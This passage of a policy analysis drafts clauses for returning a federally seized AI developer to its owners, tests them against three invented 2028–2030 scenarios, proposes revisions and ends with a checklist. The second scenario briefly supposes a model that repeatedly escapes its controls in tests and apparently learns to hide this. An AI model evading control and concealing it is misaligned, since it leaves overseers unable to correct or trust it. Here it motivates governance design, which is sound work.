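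> Clause 3. Inventories. Within 30 days after control begins, an independent inspector shall list the company's property, contracts, debts, staff and computing capacity, and lock away a copy of each model. The inspector shall make a second list in the 30 days before return. The Secretary shall log every copy of a model that an agency makes and delete it at return unless this Act lets the agency keep it.

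The exit chapter can list what passes to the company, following the precedent of the list of what passed to USEC under the 1996 act. The main alternative is a promise to return the property in good repair, as in 1918.

> Clause 4. Accounts. Within 180 days after return, the Secretary shall state what the United States owes the owners and what the company owes the United States. If the owners are due money, the Secretary shall pay them at least 75 percent of the stated sum on the same day. Either side may take the rest of the dispute to the Court of Federal Claims within one year.

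Precedent: the advance payments in the Defense Production Act of 1950. Main alternative: settlement "as soon as practicable," as in 1920.

> Clause 5. Claims. A person whom the company harmed during federal control shall sue the Federal AI Agent and not the company. The President shall name the Agent before control ends. The person shall sue within two years after discovering the harm, and no later than ten years after return. The United States shall pay any judgment.

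Precedent: the federal agent for railroad lawsuits in 1920. Main alternative: leaving the claims with a bankrupt old company, as at General Motors.

> Clause 6. The board. If the United States holds no shares, the directors who served before the takeover shall resume their seats at return, and the owners shall elect a new board within 90 days. If the United States holds shares, private shareholders shall elect two of the nine directors once it has sold a quarter of them, five once it has sold more than half, and all nine once it has sold the rest.

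Precedent: the gradual handover that Congress planned for Conrail. Main alternative: letting the government's directors stay until the next ordinary election.

> Clause 7. Rights after return. The United States keeps only these rights: for two years, to test new models before release and to buy a fixed share of the company's computing capacity; for three years, to retake control if the Panel finds that the company has lost control of a model; for five years, to block foreign buyers; and to enforce security standards for model weights until a general law replaces them.

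Precedent: Conrail's five-year covenants. Main alternative: a golden share with no end date, as at US Steel.

> Clause 8. Audit and reports. The Comptroller General shall audit the takeover and the return, and shall report to Congress every six months until the last account is closed and the last right under clause 7 has ended.

The precedent is GAO's oversight of the 2008 rescues, which lasted until the Treasury had sold everything. The main alternative is a special oversight body that closes on a set date, as the Congressional Oversight Panel did.

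Each of the three invented cases below begins with a takeover on February 1, 2028.

### The danger passes in month 5

The President seizes the use of a developer because only its model can break into the computers that run the power grid.

| Date | Event | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2028 | Federal control begins | |
| March 2 | The inspector finishes the first inventory | 3 |
| June 20 | Power companies have fixed the flaws, and two rivals have equally capable models | |
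| June 26 | The owners ask the Panel for a finding | 2 |
| August 10 | The Panel finds for the owners | 2 |
| September 9 | The Secretary returns the company | 2 |
| March 8, 2029 | The Secretary must state the accounts and pay the first 75% | 4 |

Under Clause 2, the owners get their company back less than 12 weeks after the danger passes, even though the Panel and the Secretary both use all the time they are allowed.

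All of this depends on the Panel having members in June 2028. If the President has not nominated them, or the Senate has not confirmed them, the owners have no one to ask, and control continues until February 2030, more than 19 months after the danger passed. A President who wanted to keep the company could cause this delay by not nominating anyone.

The first revision therefore adds to clause 2:

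> If the Panel has fewer than five members, the chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington shall fill the empty seats within 14 days from a list that the National Academy of Sciences maintains. The Secretary shall bear the burden of proving that the company is still more dangerous than similar companies. If the Panel divides equally or misses its deadline, the Secretary shall return the company.

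Letting judges fill the seats has a precedent in Conrail, whose special court could have appointed trustees if the government had sold too slowly. The burden-of-proof rule comes from the FRONTIER Act, which puts the burden on the Secretary of Commerce when a developer challenges a provisional order.

This revision creates legal and practical problems. The Constitution lets Congress give courts the power to appoint lesser officials, but the government could argue that people who can overrule a cabinet secretary are too important for courts to appoint. New members would also have only a few weeks to understand the company's models. The independent verifiers described in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) could help, because they would already have been assessing the largest developers and would have their own records. Still, the Panel might sometimes miss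 its deadline on a hard case, which would force the government to return a dangerous company.

### The danger is still disputed at month 24

In the second case, the government seizes the use of a developer whose newest model has repeatedly escaped its controls in tests. The company's researchers say they have fixed the problem, but the Secretary's experts think the model has learned to hide it.

| Date | Event | Clause |
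|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2029 | The owners ask for a finding from the Panel, which has one empty seat | 2 |
| November 15 | The Panel divides three to three, so it makes no finding | 2 |
| December 3 | The Secretary asks Congress for six more months | 1 |
| January 24, 2030 | The House passes an extension, but the Senate does not vote on it | 1 |
| February 1 | Federal control ends | 1 |
| February 4 | The President seizes the company again on the same evidence | |

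Clause 1 decides the case under the original draft, but the draft has two serious gaps. First, the disputed model goes back with the company. The government may test new models before their release, but the company could use this one internally, for example to help train its successor, without releasing anything. Second, the President can avoid the end date by starting a new takeover three days later. Clause 7 limits the power to retake the company, but it does not clearly override the original seizure power in the main part of the statute.

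Extending control of the whole company would be a heavy-handed way to deal with one model. The second revision separates them, with an addition to clause 7:

> If at least three members of the Panel consider a model too dangerous to return, an independent custodian shall keep it, along with any model trained mainly on its outputs. The Panel shall review the decision every year. After three years, the Panel shall return the model, order its destruction, or transfer it to the United States. The United States shall pay the company for the profit lost during custody and the value of any model destroyed or transferred.

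It also adds a sentence to clause 1:

> The President may not take control of the company again, under any part of this Act, unless the facts differ materially from those known before its return.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule against repeating a provisional order on the same facts. Its orders also cover models trained in substantial part on a restricted model's outputs. Without a rule like this, the company could use saved outputs to train a close copy of the model in custody.

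With both revisions, the tied vote on November 15 would return the company to its owners by December 15, about seven weeks before the end date, and the three worried members could keep the model in custody. The owners would get back their staff, customers and older models, and the government could contain the model without running the whole company.

If the company would have made $10 billion from the model in its first year, taxpayers would owe about that much for a year's custody. Three of the Panel's seven members could withhold the company's most valuable product even if the other four thought it was safe. The rule on derived models could cover a lot of harmless work, because developers often use one model's outputs to train the next.

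Custody also would not stop the researchers from building something similar again. Clause 7 lets the government test a new model before release, not before training. Extending that right to training would bring back much of the federal control that was supposed to end. A general law like the FRONTIER Act would be a better way to deal with this danger. If Congress has not passed one, some of the danger will remain after the company is returned. The ban on a second takeover makes this worse in one respect, because the President would have to wait for new evidence even if the old evidence turned out to be right.

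### The researchers leave and nobody wants to buy

In the third case, the government buys the company instead of seizing its use.

| Date | Event | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2028 | The government buys every share for $400 billion and moves the staff to federal pay | |
| December 15 | 300 of the 500 researchers have left | |
| May 1, 2029 | The Secretary asks the Panel for a finding | 2 |
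| June 15 | The Panel finds the company no more dangerous than its rivals | 2 |
| July 15 | The deadline for return passes without a single bid | 2 |
| February 1, 2030 | Federal control ends, but the government still owns every share | 1 and 6 |

The draft contradicts itself. Clause 1 ends federal control, but clause 6 gives private shareholders seats on the board only as the government sells its shares. There are no private shareholders, so only the government can choose the directors. The Secretary would presumably keep running the company, and a court would have trouble ordering him to return it because there would be no one to receive it.

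If the government had seized only the use of the company, the owners would have taken it back whatever its condition. The outcome would then have depended on a large dispute under clause 4 about how many of the researchers had left because of the takeover.

The third revision adds to clause 6:

> If the United States still holds shares on the day this chapter requires their return, the shares pass to three independent trustees. The chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington shall appoint the trustees, who shall choose the board. Within 12 months the trustees shall sell the company, whole or in parts, for the best price they can get. If no one buys it, they shall close it, sell its equipment and give its models to the custodian. The United States shall pay the company's necessary costs during those months.

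In 1981, Congress chose selling the company in parts as the fallback for Conrail. For an AI developer, the natural dividing line is between research and computing, as Schneier and Sanders draw it. A buyer who did not want a research team reduced to 200 people might still want the data centers.

The last sentence of the revision is necessary because the trustees would have to pay wages and electricity bills while they looked for buyers. Congress might resist spending more on a failing company. The U.S. Senate bill for a public AI fund, for example, bars using the fund's money to keep an AI company from failing.

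A forced sale would also be expensive. Buyers who knew the trustees' deadline could wait for the price to fall. If the data centers and other assets eventually brought in $30 billion, taxpayers would lose $370 billion of the purchase price. But most of that loss would have occurred when the researchers left, and postponing the sale would not bring them back.

New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* would instead turn failed AI companies into public research utilities, funding the conversion with levies on the industry. The government would pay only for physical infrastructure and proven intellectual property. Unlike closing the company, this would keep the service running for people who depend on it. The approach makes some sense for a company that failed in the market, but it is a bad default for one that failed under federal control, because officials who ran the company badly could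 end up keeping it.

It would be much better to keep the researchers from leaving. A further clause could do this with money:

> Clause 9. Staff. During federal control, the Secretary shall pay each employee at least as much as before the takeover, counting the yearly value of any shares the employee would have received. An employee who still works for the company one year after return shall receive a bonus of one year's pay.

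If the 500 researchers earned an average of $4 million a year, including shares, their bonuses would cost up to $2 billion, or half a percent of what the government paid for the company. But voters might reasonably object to paying government employees millions of dollars, and the bonus might not be enough to keep the researchers. The government's purchase would turn their existing shares into cash, so many of them could afford to leave. Others would refuse to work for the government at any salary. The clause would improve the odds of returning a working company, but Congress should still plan for the trustees.

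### A checklist for any exit chapter

The best answer to each question is yes. If the answer to either of the first two is no, the government could stay in control indefinitely. The other questions mostly affect how much the company is worth when it is returned and who pays for the damage.

1. Does control end on a fixed date if nobody acts?
2. Does an extension require a new law, instead of a decision by the officials in control?
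3. Can control end early if someone outside the controlling agency finds that a stated condition is met?
4. Are there rules for empty seats, tied votes and missed deadlines?
5. Does the condition still work if the government controls every leading company in the industry?
6. Can the owners ask for the company's return and present their own evidence?
7. Does an independent inspector record what the government takes and check it again at return, including every copy of the model weights?
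8. Do the owners receive most of the government's own estimate of what it owes soon after return, even if they dispute it?
9. Do people with claims know whom to sue, including those who discover the harm years later?
10. Do the government's directors leave by a certain date, even if it has not sold its shares?
11. Is there a plan for a company that nobody will buy?
12. Do the most important employees have a reason to stay until after the return?
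13. Can the government hold back a dangerous model without keeping the company, and does it have to pay for doing so?
14. Does every right the government keeps have an end date, or a general law that will replace it?
15. Does the President need new evidence to take the company again?
16. Do the rules on return, payment and claims survive if a court strikes down the takeover?
17. Does an independent auditor keep reporting until the last account is closed?
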